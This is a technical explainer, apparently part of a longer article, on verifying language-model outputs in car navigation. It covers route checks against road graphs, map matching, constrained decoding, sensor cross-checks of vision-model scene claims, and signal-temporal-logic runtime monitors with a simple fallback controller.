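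If a driver asks for the coast road and the model adds a coastal town as a "via" point (an intermediate stop), the routing engine has to route through that town. If the model picks the wrong town, the route is still legal but includes a pointless detour.

### What Google's map grounding returns

Grounding with Google Maps is a feature of Gemini models. The model decides when to search Google Maps and writes its answer from the results. The developer receives the answer with a list of the places used, each with a title, a link and a place ID, and markers showing which part of the text each place supports. Documentation for Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, shows how to use the place ID to look up the coordinates in a separate step.

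These markings let a program find sentences without a source. In a sample response from Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Maps in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the marked text includes the statement that a restaurant is good for children and offers takeaway food, but not the next sentence, which gives its rating as 4.2 stars. A marked sentence may still misreport its source, and the developer has to check for that separately.

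By default, the feature searches only for places. If the developer switches on routing, it also returns a travel time, a distance and a polyline, which is the route's shape encoded as text. The model still writes the directions. In Google Cloud's example of a walk in New York, the model's directions are to go south on 6th Avenue and turn right onto West 44th Street. The listed route data does not include a separate set of turns, so a developer would have to work them out from the polyline to check the directions.

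Google warns developers who use its separate agent tools to verify the model's final response, because it may not contain the exact information the tools returned. For voice assistants, Google requires the sources to appear on a companion screen, which is of little use to a driver.

### Errors that remain

When the system matches a name to a place, it can pick the wrong one of the two Miller Gap trailheads. The car's position may not prevent this, because Google describes its grounding tool as a text search in which the user's location is unlikely to influence queries for a specific place.

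The robot study measured a similar problem with 5,000 machine-written queries about some 300 campus buildings. When the query named the building, the software's top choice was correct 97.6% of the time. When the query was indirect, such as "find a place to eat", or mentioned a second building as a distraction, accuracy fell to 74.8%. GPT-4o did better on the indirect queries, at 87.4%. Offering the user the five best matches would have corrected most of the errors on named buildings, but only about 28% of the errors on the harder queries.

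Overture Maps Foundation's *Open Spatial & Location Grounding for AI* promotes permanent identifiers for places because one restaurant can appear in a dozen datasets under slightly different names and coordinates. These identifiers keep software from confusing two entries, but they can't determine which trailhead a driver meant.

The easiest check is for the assistant to read back the destination with a detail that separates it from others of the same name, for example "Miller Gap trailhead in the next county, an hour and fifty minutes". The engine has already computed the time, and a driver who expected half an hour will object. If the search returns two close matches, the assistant should ask which one the driver means before it starts navigation.

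If the model leaves "avoid toll roads" out of the tool call, the engine returns the 8-minute route in the example above, which uses a toll road. That route is valid and the shortest, so checking whether its roads connect will not reveal the mistake.

*Constraint-Aware Route Recommendation from Natural Language via Hierarchical LLM Agents* (2025) offers a way to test for this before release. Each of its 100 requests comes with a reference list of the places, restrictions and preferences that the software should extract, so a missing item is easy to find. *MobilityBench* (2026) also includes requests with places to pass through and things to avoid, but it doesn't let the assistant ask for clarification, so it can't measure how much asking would help.

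The easiest check in the car is a short confirmation such as "avoiding tolls". Ordinary software should build it from the arguments of the tool call, because a model writing it from the conversation may produce "avoiding tolls" even when the tool call contains no such setting.

Sometimes the routing tool has no field for a constraint the driver needs. Google's overview of its route tool lists travel modes, departure times and intermediate stops, but not vehicle height or length. An assistant for truck drivers that relies on this tool would have to tell the driver that it cannot apply a height or length restriction. CAR-bench tests whether assistants report this kind of limitation.

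A stale map can cause errors during path search because the engine treats every segment in its map as open. Suppose the road from C to B has closed but is still in the map. The driver discovers this at C, two minutes into the trip, and has to take the 8-minute road to D. The trip takes 10 minutes, but with an up-to-date map the engine would have chosen the 9-minute route through B.

The cheapest check is to request live traffic data, which can reveal a recent closure but is off by default in Google's agent tools. Requests that use it cost $14 per thousand, compared with $7 for basic ones, after a free monthly allowance. To control costs, Google suggests instructing the model to use live traffic only when the user asks for a current travel time. That may suit a trip-planning website, but a car's assistant should use live traffic for every route the car is about to start.

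Live data will still miss some closures. G-DRAGON searches for a new path if an obstacle stops the robot. This would help with a closed road only if the software first removed the blocked segment from the graph. Otherwise, the engine may return the same route.

A model that rewrites the routing engine's instructions can turn "keep left" into "turn left", or drop an exit number, even when every earlier stage has worked correctly. The simplest protection is to have the navigation software speak the turns from fixed templates, with road names and distances copied directly from the route, and leave the rest of the conversation to the model.

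Luo and colleagues observe that routing engines already phrase turns with a few common verbs, such as "turn", "keep" and "continue", so little is lost by using the engine's own wording. If a carmaker still wants the model to word the directions, this regularity makes it easier for a program to extract the road names, turn directions and distances from the model's text and compare them with the engine's list before the car reads the directions aloud.

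## Checking a written route against the road map

Comparing a model's wording with the engine's list works only when an engine computed the route. A driver may have directions from a chatbot on a phone, or ask for a scenic drive and get a list of roads the model chose. A program can check such a list directly against the road graph. For an ordinary trip, a car that stores the graph should compute its own route. The check is useful when the driver wants the model's choice of roads, and when engineers need to score thousands of written routes before release.

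### Five tests

The program needs the written steps, the starting point and the coordinates of the destination. Those coordinates must come from a map search, because the model's reply may contain the wrong place. When Chen and colleagues first asked Mistral for directions to Shot Tower State Park in Virginia, it produced a route of about 2,500 miles to Austin, Nevada. They asked whether the park was in Nevada, and the reply was "Yes". A program that took the destination from the model's reply would check that the route ended in Nevada and miss the error.

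In the pseudocode below, every road segment has a direction, so a two-way street counts as two segments and a one-way street as one.

```
check(steps, start, destination, map):

  for each step i:
      roads[i] = segments whose name or number matches step i
      if roads[i] is empty: reject "no such road"

  here = segments of roads[1] within 200 m of start
  if here is empty: reject "begins in the wrong place"

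  for each step i except the last:
      reach = segments of roads[i] that a car can get to
              from here without leaving roads[i]
      joins = pairs (a, b) with a in reach and b in roads[i+1],
              where b begins at the end of a, or a ramp links them
      if joins is empty: reject "gap after step i"
      legal = pairs in joins where the map allows the turn
              and its angle fits the written instruction
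      if legal is empty: reject "wrong turn after step i"
      here = every b in legal

  last = segments of the final road that a car can get to from here
  if none passes within 200 m of destination:
      reject "ends in the wrong place"

  written = length of the shortest drive that follows every step
  best    = length of the shortest route from start to destination
  if written / best > 1.5: flag "too long"
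  otherwise: accept
```

The name test catches invented roads, such as Miller Gap Road. How strictly it should match names is a matter of judgement. Mistral wrote "VA-29 S/Lee Hwy" for a road whose number is US-29, and an exact match would reject that name even though drivers would understand it. But a loose match could accept the invented "Hogsback Rd" as the real Hogback Mountain Road. The program can match names fairly loosely because it keeps every candidate. If the map contains forty Main Streets, the later tests discard those that don't connect to the rest of the route.

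The connection test catches gaps, the most common major error in the 2024 study. It needs an exception for ramps, because directions such as "merge onto I-66" usually don't name the ramp. The exception should cover only segments that the map marks as ramps, or the test will miss real gaps.

The turn test catches forbidden turns and instructions to turn left where the next road goes right. Joining a motorway in the wrong direction is harder to catch, because both directions are legal. The program usually detects this mistake one step later. For example, if a route takes I-95 South instead of I-95 North, the car never reaches the next exit, which lies to the north, so the program reports a gap. If the next road meets I-95 both north and south of where the car joined, only the last two tests can catch the error.

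The destination test detects a route whose steps connect but that ends in the wrong place. In the study, five of the nine written routes ended more than a mile from their destination.

*REASONMAP* (2026), a benchmark of metro maps from 30 cities, includes such a program. It checks that the first and last stations match the request, that each line exists and serves the stations named, and that each leg starts where the previous one ended. The program treats "Line 1", "Route 1" and "1" as the same name. Metro passengers have no turn restrictions to obey, so it needs only about a dozen lines of code.

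### The length test on nine real routes

The 2024 study's published data are enough to try the length test, with Waze's distance used in place of the shortest route. Because the study counts length in two ways, each cell gives two ratios. The first is the published length divided by Waze's distance, and the second adds the gaps to the published length before dividing. GPT-4's two ratios for the paintball centre are the same because its published length already includes the gaps.

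| Destination | GPT-4 | Gemini | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stadium (21 miles) | 1.01 / 1.51 | 0.96 / 1.73 | 0.94 / 1.10 |
| Paintball centre (30.2 miles) | 1.29 / 1.29 | 0.20 / 1.13 | 1.07 / 3.83 |
| State park (291.4 miles) | 0.93 / 1.01 | 1.59 / 2.14 | 0.20 / 1.16 |

When the ratios use the published lengths, only Gemini's 462.2-mile drive to the state park exceeds the limit of 1.5. Adding the gaps to the lengths puts three more routes over the limit, one of them barely. The two ratios of 0.20 are also suspicious, because no connected route can be shorter than the shortest one, but those two routes look normal when the gaps count as driving.

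GPT-4's route to the state park passes the length test with or without its gaps. It is 270.69 miles long without them and 293 with them, and the longer figure is within 1% of Waze's distance. But the route has four major gaps, two turns in the wrong direction and a wrong exit. Mistral's route to the stadium is 19.69 miles long, or 23.1 with gaps, against Waze's 21, and has three major gaps and a turn in the wrong direction. The connection and turn tests can flag both routes, and the destination test would also flag GPT-4's, which ended more than a mile from the park. Without gaps, the routes are 0.93 and 0.94 times as long as Waze's, but these ratios don't prove either route wrong, because Waze may prefer a faster road that is slightly longer.

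The program also has to measure the route's length instead of relying on the stated total. Gemini's reply gave the distance to the state park as "approximately 290 miles", almost exactly Waze's figure, so a test relying on that number would have passed the worst route in the table. The distances Gemini gave for the individual steps add up to only 230 miles. One step was to stay on I-66 East for 45 miles, although that road ends in Washington, about 20 miles from the campus. Adding a comparison of each stated distance with the map to the five tests would take little extra work.

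A long route may also be what the driver asked for. If the request includes a coastal town, the program should compare the route with the shortest one through that town.

### Turning points into roads

Some outputs consist of points instead of road names. Google's map grounding can return a polyline, and a vision-language-action model produces a path as a series of positions. The car's satellite fixes are also points, and software has to work out which road they belong to, a step called map matching, before it can tell whether the driver has followed a direction.

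Matching each satellite position to the nearest road often fails, because the position can be off by more than the distance between a motorway and the service road beside it. Newson and Krumm (2009), in *Hidden Markov Map Matching Through Noise and Sparseness*, used a hidden Markov model, a statistical model for inferring a hidden state from noisy measurements. Here the hidden state is the road the car is on, and the model combines two kinds of probability to infer it.

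The emission probability measures how well a single fix fits a road:

emission = 1/(σ√(2π)) × exp(−½ × (distance from fix to road / σ)²)

Here σ is the typical error of the satellite positioning. The transition probability measures how well a pair of roads fits two successive fixes:

transition = (1/β) × exp(−d/β)

The software calculates the straight-line distance between the two fixes and the driving distance between the matched points on the two roads. The absolute difference between these distances is d. On the correct roads, the two distances are nearly equal. The constant β sets how quickly the probability falls as d increases.

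Suppose a car is on a motorway, and its next fix is 12 metres from the motorway but only 8 metres from the service road. If σ is 10 metres, the emission probability favours the service road by about 1.5 to 1. The fixes are 50 metres apart. The drive along the motorway is 51 metres, so d is 1 metre. Reaching the service road means leaving at the next exit and doubling back, a drive of 1,500 metres, so d is 1,450 metres. If β is 100 metres, the transition probability favours the motorway by about two million to one, which outweighs the emission probability's preference for the service road.

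The Viterbi algorithm finds the sequence of roads with the highest product of all these probabilities. For each candidate road at each fix, it keeps only the best sequence that ends there, so it doesn't have to list every combination. Developers can also add road rules, as *Neural Augmented Kalman Filters for Road Network assisted GNSS positioning* (2025) does by encoding one-way streets in the transition probabilities. Newson and Krumm matched whole trips after the drive, but research on matching during the drive still relies mainly on hidden Markov models, according to *RLOMM* (2025).

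Newson and Krumm ignored roads more than 200 metres from a GPS fix and ruled out any transition whose driving distance exceeded the straight-line distance by 2,000 metres or more. When no candidates remain, the chain of matched roads breaks. In a route written by a language model, such a break corresponds to a gap in the directions.

Map matching can also hide errors, because it looks for a plausible path near the points. If a model's points are half a mile apart, the software joins them by the shortest drive, so the matched path is connected even if the model's output didn't include those roads. A checker should therefore report how far the matched path is from the original points.

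### Allowing only roads that connect

A developer who controls how the model's tokens are chosen can prevent gaps from the start. The method, constrained decoding, is the one that kept the campus robot's model to real building names: software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) lists three libraries that provide it: llguidance, Outlines and XGrammar. For a route, the rule is that each segment must begin where the previous one ended:

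new P(b) = P(b) × A(a, b) / sum over all segments c of P(c) × A(a, c)

A(a, b) is 1 if a car can drive directly from segment a to segment b, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model gives a 60% probability to a road that does not touch the current one, 30% to the road on the left and 10% to the road on the right. The rule removes the first option and rescales the others to 75% and 25%.

*TrajDLM* (2026) is a language model that generates trips as sequences of road segments. Its software fixes the first segment to the origin, allows only adjacent segments after that, and blocks segments the trip has already used unless there is no other way to continue.

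A route can be bad even if every step is legal. In the example, the model's first choice was a road that doesn't exist, which suggests that the model was no longer representing the car's position correctly, so its second choice may be just as unreliable. TrajDLM reduces this problem by computing the shortest remaining distance to the destination with Dijkstra's algorithm and adjusting the probabilities accordingly, which means the shortest-path calculation determines much of the route.

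Another option is to fill the gaps after the model writes the route. *Graph Optimization Foundation Model* (2025) replaces each jump between unconnected junctions with the shortest path between them. This works well for a missing side street. But Mistral's corrected route to the state park had 59 miles of written road and 279 miles of gaps. Filling them would produce a 338-mile drive that passes the length test at 1.16, but the search algorithm would have supplied 83% of it.

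### A second model as the checker

A road graph has no rules for checking whether a route visits the sights in a pleasant order or whether an instruction like "turn left after the bank" is right, so several groups have used a second language model to judge the first model's output.

*SMAP* (2026) plans sightseeing routes, which are ordered lists of stops rather than turns. One model drafts the route, and a second checks the draft against a map image and a list of places, then corrects it. In an example from Qinzhou, China, the draft placed a park to the east of the centre. The corrected version placed it to the south-east, at the bottom of the map, and swapped two other stops to avoid doubling back. *SMAP* then trains the first model on such pairs, with the corrected route as the good answer and the draft as the bad one. Its dataset contains 3,000 requests.

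After training, the larger model was still wrong in 14.0% of its statements about where things were, and the smaller model in 20.4%. PaperNotes' *SMAP*, a third-party summary, puts the larger model's error rate before training at 31.9% and GPT-5's at 13.3%. The second model's corrections may account for little of the improvement. According to PaperNotes, the smaller model had already reached 22.1% by imitating routes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so training on corrected drafts lowered its error rate by only 1.7 percentage points.

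Gemini 2.5 Pro also corrected the drafts and graded the results, so any blind spot it has would affect all three stages. But on a sample of 100 routes, its error counts agreed fairly well with those of human graders, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. SMAP's documentation rules out its use for real-time navigation and safety-critical decisions.

*GROKE* (Shami, Dey and colleagues, 2026) tests directions by having a model follow them. Gemini 3 Pro first splits the text into simple moves and picks out the landmarks, which software looks up in OpenStreetMap. At each step, the model receives the stretch of road ahead, up to the next junction, with nearby landmarks marked as left, right, ahead or behind. It then chooses the next point on the map graph. The directions count as usable if the model finishes within 25 metres of the destination.

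The model reached the destination on 66.4% of 700 sets of human-written directions. A simple program that searched the text for phrases such as "turn left" and took the road with the closest angle reached it on 18.0%. The program could not use the two or three landmarks mentioned in each set of directions, so the difference shows what a language model can add.

GROKE is too strict, though. People following the same directions in Street View succeeded 86% of the time, so it failed at least 19% of the directions even though a person could follow them. In a separate sample of 100, its results correlated only weakly (about 0.3) with human ratings of whether the directions were usable. Each check also used about 44,000 tokens, and GROKE cannot check landmarks that are missing from the map, such as a house with a red door.

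The clearest evidence on how to divide the work comes from Aghzal, Yue and colleagues' *Evaluating Vision-Language Models as Evaluators in Path Planning* (2024). They showed nine models pictures of two paths through a maze and asked which path better suited a given situation. One situation involved a large truck that has trouble with sharp turns. GPT-4o chose a path with four sharp turns over a path with one, and its explanation incorrectly stated that the chosen path had fewer.

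| Model | Picture only | Picture and measurements | Measurements only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 86.0% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 50.2% | 73.1% | 73.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 50.1% | 52.4% | 51.4% |

Of the nine models, only GPT-4o clearly beat the 50% expected from guessing when given the flat pictures alone. Most of the models improved sharply when the prompt listed each path's length, clearance and number of sharp turns. They could generally identify which qualities mattered for a truck but could not determine them from the image. LLaVA-NeXT-7B chose the first path in 1,028 of 1,050 cases, and in 1,041 when the researchers swapped the order, and its stated reasons were made up. After training on 13,500 examples, it still scored at chance with pictures alone but reached 96% when it also had the measurements.

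All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones probably read pictures better. Even so, a program should measure the route, because it can do so exactly. A model can then judge how well the measurements fit the driver's request. PaperNotes similarly suggests replacing SMAP's second model with executable road-network rules.

### Sending the errors back to the model

When a check fails, the software can return the error to the model and ask for another attempt. Wu and Mitra (2024) tried this in *Can LLMs plan paths with extra hints from solvers?*, using three models and flat maps with obstacles. A constraint solver, software that tests whether a set of mathematical conditions can all hold, checked each path exactly. It reported whether the path began and ended in the right areas and which parts hit an obstacle. The models had up to 20 rounds on ten hand-made problems and up to five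 rounds on 100 random ones.

Without hints, the models solved little beyond the simplest problems. With collision reports, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved at least 90% of the random problems with up to three obstacles, but only 25% of those with four and 15% of those with five. GPT-4o solved only 15% of those with three. In 60 attempts at the two hardest hand-made problems, which need about 25 segments and some backtracking, the models succeeded once.

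More detailed hints had mixed effects. Wu and Mitra added a list of safe points to aim for and told the model which part of its last path was sound. Claude's success rate rose from 40% to 90% on a problem called Canyon but fell from 80% to 20% on another called Spiral. Adding a picture of the problem did not consistently help.

The solver never accepted a path that hit an obstacle, so the models' failures wasted time but did no harm. Checks on a real route are less complete, so each retry gives a bad route another chance to pass. Suppose a checking program misses 5% of bad routes, independently of one another. If a model submits 20 bad routes in a row, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A car's software should allow the model one or two corrections and then have the routing engine compute the route.

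### Errors that are not on the map

All five tests depend on the map being right. Suppose a bridge closed last week and the map still shows it as open. A route across it can still pass, because the map includes the bridge's name, connects it to the roads on both sides, and shows the turn onto it as legal. The length test doesn't help either, because the shortest route in the comparison crosses the same bridge. Live traffic data helps only once someone has reported the closure, as with a computed route. If a tree fell across the road ten minutes ago, the first evidence will probably come from the car's cameras or the driver.

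An outdated map can also make the program reject correct directions, such as those that use a road opened last month. Newson and Krumm describe a similar problem in map matching, where the chain of matches can break if the car is on a road or in a parking structure that the map lacks. Reference data for much smaller networks also contain mistakes. Three experts reviewed the metro questions and reference routes for REASONMAP and found errors in about 16% of them, which the team then corrected.

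A map check also cannot detect a misunderstood request. For the stadium trip in the 2024 study, the researchers specified the first weekend game in August, but Gemini planned for Friday 2 August, so even correct directions would have brought the driver to the right garage a day early.

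## Checking scene descriptions and commands against sensors and rules

A car's cameras may record a fallen tree long before it appears on any map. A vision-language model can turn the image into a statement the car can use, such as "the lane ahead is blocked". But these models can write equally fluent statements when the image contains almost no information, so the car needs to check each statement before acting on it. It also needs to check commands, because a planned path can be dangerous even if the model described the scene correctly.

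### Answers that barely depend on the picture

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 vision-language models on DriveBench, a set of 20,498 question-and-answer pairs about road scenes. Each model answered in 17 settings: one with clean images, 15 with images degraded by simulated conditions such as fog, darkness, motion blur or a failed camera, and one with no image.

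In one part of the test, the models had to choose whether another road user was going ahead, turning left or turning right. People got 93.3% of these questions right with clean images. The table gives the accuracy of seven models with clean images and with completely black ones.

| Model | Clean image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
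| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

Four of the seven models did about as well without an image as with one. This is partly because each question named the camera and gave the object's position in pixels, and a car near the middle of the front camera's image is usually going ahead. LLaVA-1.5 chose "going ahead" every time. The other three models lost more than 20 points without an image, which is the better result because answers that depend on the scene should get worse when the image is removed.

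Damaged images sharply lowered people's accuracy but barely changed most models' scores. When Xie and colleagues mentioned the damage in the question, for example by referring to "the snowy day", most models' accuracy fell, partly because some of them replied that the image did not show enough to decide. The models evidently had some information about the damage, but it affected their answers only when the question mentioned the damage.

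All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, ran a similar test on five others, most of them newer, adding glare, fog, motion blur and smeared patches to the images. No model's accuracy fell by more than 2.2 points on questions from French driving theory tests, probably because many of them can be answered largely from general knowledge of traffic rules. The damage had a larger effect on questions about which objects were present, how many there were and what they were doing. Glare cut the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B on these questions from 42.1% to 29.5%. Its confidence did not fall to match, so the average gap between confidence and accuracy widened from 49.5 to 63.4 points. A car therefore can't rely on low confidence to show when an answer needs checking.

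A test outside driving also suggests that how well models score without the image depends heavily on the questions. The 2026 study *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* used questions that models could not answer from the phrasing or from general knowledge, and found that the accuracy of open models collapsed without the image. DriveBench's black-image scores partly measure how easy its questions were to guess.

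The small open models that might fit in a car still have serious faults. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) used software to add fog, rain or snow to photographs of clear-weather scenes. On average, the six models tested changed 29% of their yes-or-no answers. This figure is hard to interpret by itself, because some answers ought to stay the same and the study counted every change, right or wrong. The results are clearer for negated questions about the weather scenes. Five of the six models scored between 37% and 52% on these, where guessing would give 50%. The sixth, Qwen2.5-VL, scored 73%.

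An overall score can also hide a dangerous bias. Two of the models, PaliGemma and SmolVLM, each answered 66.7% of the questions about weather scenes correctly. But when the correct answer was "yes", for instance because the driver needed headlights, PaliGemma was right 67.8% of the time and SmolVLM only 43.8%. SmolVLM matched PaliGemma's overall score because it answered "no" to most questions.

Large models have trouble with distance and direction. In *ScenePilot-4K* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 had a normalised score of 92 out of 100 for the content of its scene descriptions, but 58 for the distance of objects from the car and 26 for their direction. Another language model wrote the reference descriptions, so the 92 partly measures agreement between two models. The low scores are still useful to an engineer, because other sensors on a car measure distance and direction.

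### Turning a claim into a sensor query

Suppose a model outputs "the lane ahead is clear" while the car is travelling at 50 km/h. Before a program can check this statement, an engineer has to define its terms. If the car takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 30 metres to stop, so "ahead" can mean the next 30 metres. "The lane" can mean a strip 3.5 metres wide along the planned path, and "clear" can mean that the strip contains nothing solid more than 20 centimetres high.

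The program then looks for objects in that strip. Lidar, a laser scanner, measures the distance to thousands of points, and the program can count the points that lie inside the strip and above the road. Radar does the same job with radio waves, less precisely. A third option is a separate detector, a neural network trained only to find road users and mark their positions. The comparison has four main outcomes:

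| Model's claim | Sensor result | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Road surface visible for 30 m, no object | Continues |
| Clear | Object at 22 m | Brakes for the object |
| Clear | Road surface visible for only 12 m | Slows to about 27 km/h, so that it can stop within 12 m |
| Blocked | Road surface visible for 30 m, no object | Eases off and checks again |

The third outcome is easy to overlook. A lidar scan with no object in it supports the claim only if the lidar could have detected an object there. One test is how far along the lane the scan still contains points from the road surface.

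In the fourth case, the model may be right, because lidar can miss a thin cable or a hole in the road. The model may instead have hallucinated the obstacle, and braking hard for no reason can cause a rear-end collision. Slowing gently gives the sensors time for more scans at little risk.

The check also has to use fresh data. If the model takes one second to produce its sentence, a car at 50 km/h will have travelled 14 metres since the camera took the picture. The program should compare the claim with the newest scan and discard any claim more than a second or so old.

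It is safer to have the model fill in fixed fields, such as the type of object, its lane and its distance, than to extract claims from free text. The results on negation show that a model can confuse statements like "the lane is blocked" and "the lane is not blocked". Its sentences containing "not" are then unreliable, and a program that parses them can make the same mistake.

Some claims are hard to check with a second type of sensor. Lidar and radar don't measure the colour of a traffic light, so the only check is another camera-based detector, and if the two disagree the car should treat the light as red. Other claims can be only partly checked. If the model writes that a pedestrian is waiting for a bus, lidar can confirm that someone is standing a metre from the kerb but not what that person intends. The car should act on the position and be ready for the person to step out.

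Engineers could also give a vision-language model the data from every sensor and ask it to do the comparison. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more than 13,000 questions about real drives in bad weather. The models received camera images, plus lidar and radar data drawn as overhead maps. They struggled to judge how well each sensor could detect a given object. Many chose a cautious action but could not reliably identify where the danger was or which path was safe. Ordinary software that counts points in a strip of road is less flexible, but engineers can test exactly what it does.

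### Why two checks can fail together

Say that the model misses 5% of blocked lanes and the lidar check misses 2%. If the errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, both will miss

0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001

or one blocked lane in 1,000. The general formula is

P(both miss) = P(model misses) × P(lidar misses, given that the model missed)

and the second term equals 2% only if the errors are independent. Fog makes them dependent, because it hides obstacles from the camera and scatters the lidar's light. The invented figures below keep the same averages of 5% and 2% but concentrate the misses in fog:

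| Conditions | Share of blocked lanes | Model misses | Lidar misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 90% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Fog | 10% | 32% | 15.5% | 4.96% |
| All | 100% | 5% | 2% | 0.5% |

The combined system now misses five blocked lanes in 1,000, five times as many as the simple multiplication gave. In fog it misses about one in 20. An engineer who knew only the two averages could not have predicted these rates.

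Real sensors share causes of error. Yan and colleagues describe how fog, rain and snow degrade camera images and make lidar points sparse and unstable, while radar is less affected but provides only coarse shapes. A second detector that uses the same camera is an even weaker check than a different sensor. When Xie and colleagues damaged the images given to BEVFormer, a network that locates objects from camera pictures, its score on a standard detection measure fell from 51.7 to 30.6. They then used a vision-language model to identify the kind of damage and choose software to clean the image. This raised the score to 35.4, recovering less than a quarter of the loss.

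Shared training data has a similar effect, even in perfect weather. If the model and the detector were both trained on data with almost no overturned lorries, both may miss one lying across the road. In the worst case, the model misses everything the detector misses, and the combined miss rate is 2%, the same as for the detector alone.

Engineers can measure the combined miss rate directly by counting how often both checks miss the same obstacle on recorded drives where people have marked the obstacles. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one blocked lane in 1,000 is missed by both checks, they would need about 3,000 separate examples with no double misses, and the examples would have to include fog as often as the car will meet it.

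More checks also mean more false alarms. Suppose the model wrongly reports an obstacle in 3% of clear lanes and the lidar check does so in 2%. A car that slows down for either will slow down for about 5% of clear lanes. Requiring the obstacle to appear in several scans in a row removes many of these alarms, but it also makes the car react later to real obstacles.

### When the sensors contradict the map

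Cameras and lidar also provide the missing evidence of road changes. In *Human-like Semantic Navigation for Autonomous Driving*, Ballardini and Sotelo (2025) give the example of a crossroads replaced by a roundabout. The map still shows the crossroads, so an instruction to go straight on no longer fits the road. They also describe a case where Tesla's Autopilot misinterpreted its position within a junction and entered the road on the left in the wrong direction.

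The second example shows why the car should check its position first. If the satellite fix is off by 15 metres, the car compares a correct view of the road with the wrong part of the map. The position is probably wrong if several landmarks are all displaced by the same amount, but if everything matches except one junction, the road has probably changed.

Once the car has established its position, it should use its sensors to decide what is physically in the way. A row of cones across a lane closes it, even if the map shows it as open. The car should not rely on sensors alone for legal restrictions, because they can miss a sign. If the map marks a street as one-way and the camera detects no sign, the car should still obey the restriction, since a parked van may be hiding the sign. It should also obey a no-entry sign that the camera detects but the map doesn't show.

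### Scoring a planned path against a rule

A model can describe the road correctly and still issue an unsafe command. The command may be a tool call or a path for the next few seconds. A runtime monitor, a program that checks a running system against written rules and reports violations, can test either one before the car acts on it. The monitor tests the path itself, so it works the same way whether or not the path matches the model's written reasoning.

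For quantities that change over time, engineers often write the rules in signal temporal logic, which combines comparisons, such as "the gap is at least 8 m", with words such as "always" and "eventually", each applied to a stated period. Suppose the rule is "always keep at least 8 m", and software predicts that a model's planned path will leave gaps of 12, 9 and 7 m to the car in front after one, two and three seconds. Subtracting 8 from each gap gives 4, 1 and −1, and the path's score is the smallest of these, −1.

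This number is called the robustness score. A positive score means that the path obeys the rule and gives the remaining margin. A negative one means that the path breaks the rule and gives the size of the breach. Here the path comes one metre too close, and the monitor can reject it before the car begins to follow it. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *SENTIL*, a paper on monitoring software of the same name, set out the definitions for more complicated rules:

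| Rule | Robustness score |
|---|---|
| x is at least c | x − c |
| not A | the score of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two scores |
| A or B | the larger of the two scores |
| if A, then B | the larger of B's score and A's score with its sign reversed |
| always A | the smallest score of A during the period |
| eventually A | the largest score of A during the period |

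The scores for the parts of a rule can be combined into one score. An example is the rule "if the car in front brakes at 3 m/s² or more, brake at 3 m/s² or more within one second". Suppose the car in front brakes at 5 m/s², so the "if" part scores 2, and the model's plan never brakes harder than 2 m/s² during that second, so the "then" part scores −1. The rule's score is the larger of the negated "if" score (−2) and the "then" score (−1). The result is −1, and the plan breaks the rule. If the car in front had braked at only 1 m/s², the "if" part would have scored −2, and the plan would have passed with a score of 2.

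The scores need care when a rule combines different quantities. One of SENTIL's test rules requires the car to stay within 0.3 metres of its intended line and more than 5 metres from any obstacle. The first margin can never exceed 0.3, while the second may be 20 or more on an open road. Because "and" takes the smaller score, the result will usually reflect only the car's position in its lane until an obstacle is very close. Dividing each margin by a typical value makes the two comparable.

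The predicted gaps are also uncertain, because the car in front may brake and the sensors have errors. SENTIL extends the logic with probabilities, so that a rule can require at least a 99% chance of no collision in the next ten seconds. The software learns how far each sensor's readings tend to be from the truth. It then generates many possible versions of the current situation, scores the rule on each, and counts the share with positive scores. The number of versions N needed to estimate the probability to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of being further out, is

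N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The formula requires 738 versions for an estimate within five percentage points at 95% confidence, and 18,445 for one within a single percentage point. The guarantee covers only sampling error, so if the software's model of how pedestrians move is wrong, more samples will make the estimate more precise but won't correct that error.

### Handing control to a simpler controller

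When the monitor rejects a path, the car still needs a command to follow. In a Simplex arrangement, a complex controller drives the car as long as its commands pass the monitor. When a command fails, the monitor switches control to a fallback controller that is simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly. The fallback might only keep the car in its lane and brake. It drives less well than the complex controller, but its behaviour is predictable, so engineers can base the safety argument on the monitor and the fallback and treat the language model as untrusted.

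The monitor has to switch while the fallback can still succeed. Imagine a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry, with a rule to stop at least 8 metres short of it. If the monitor waits until the gap is 8 metres, no controller can prevent the crash. It has to switch when

gap < v × t + v² / (2a) + 8

where v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the rate of braking. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the limit is 4 + 33 + 8, or about 45 metres. On a wet road, where the car may manage only 3 m/s², it is about 79 metres. If the monitor takes the state of the road from the language model, a false claim that the road is dry could delay the switch by more than 30 metres. It should use the wet figure unless another source confirms that the road is dry.

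The distance depends heavily on speed. Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) kept speeds low in *DrivingBench* when they let general-purpose models steer a real Toyota around cones. At 2 m/s, the same formula gives less than 9 metres.

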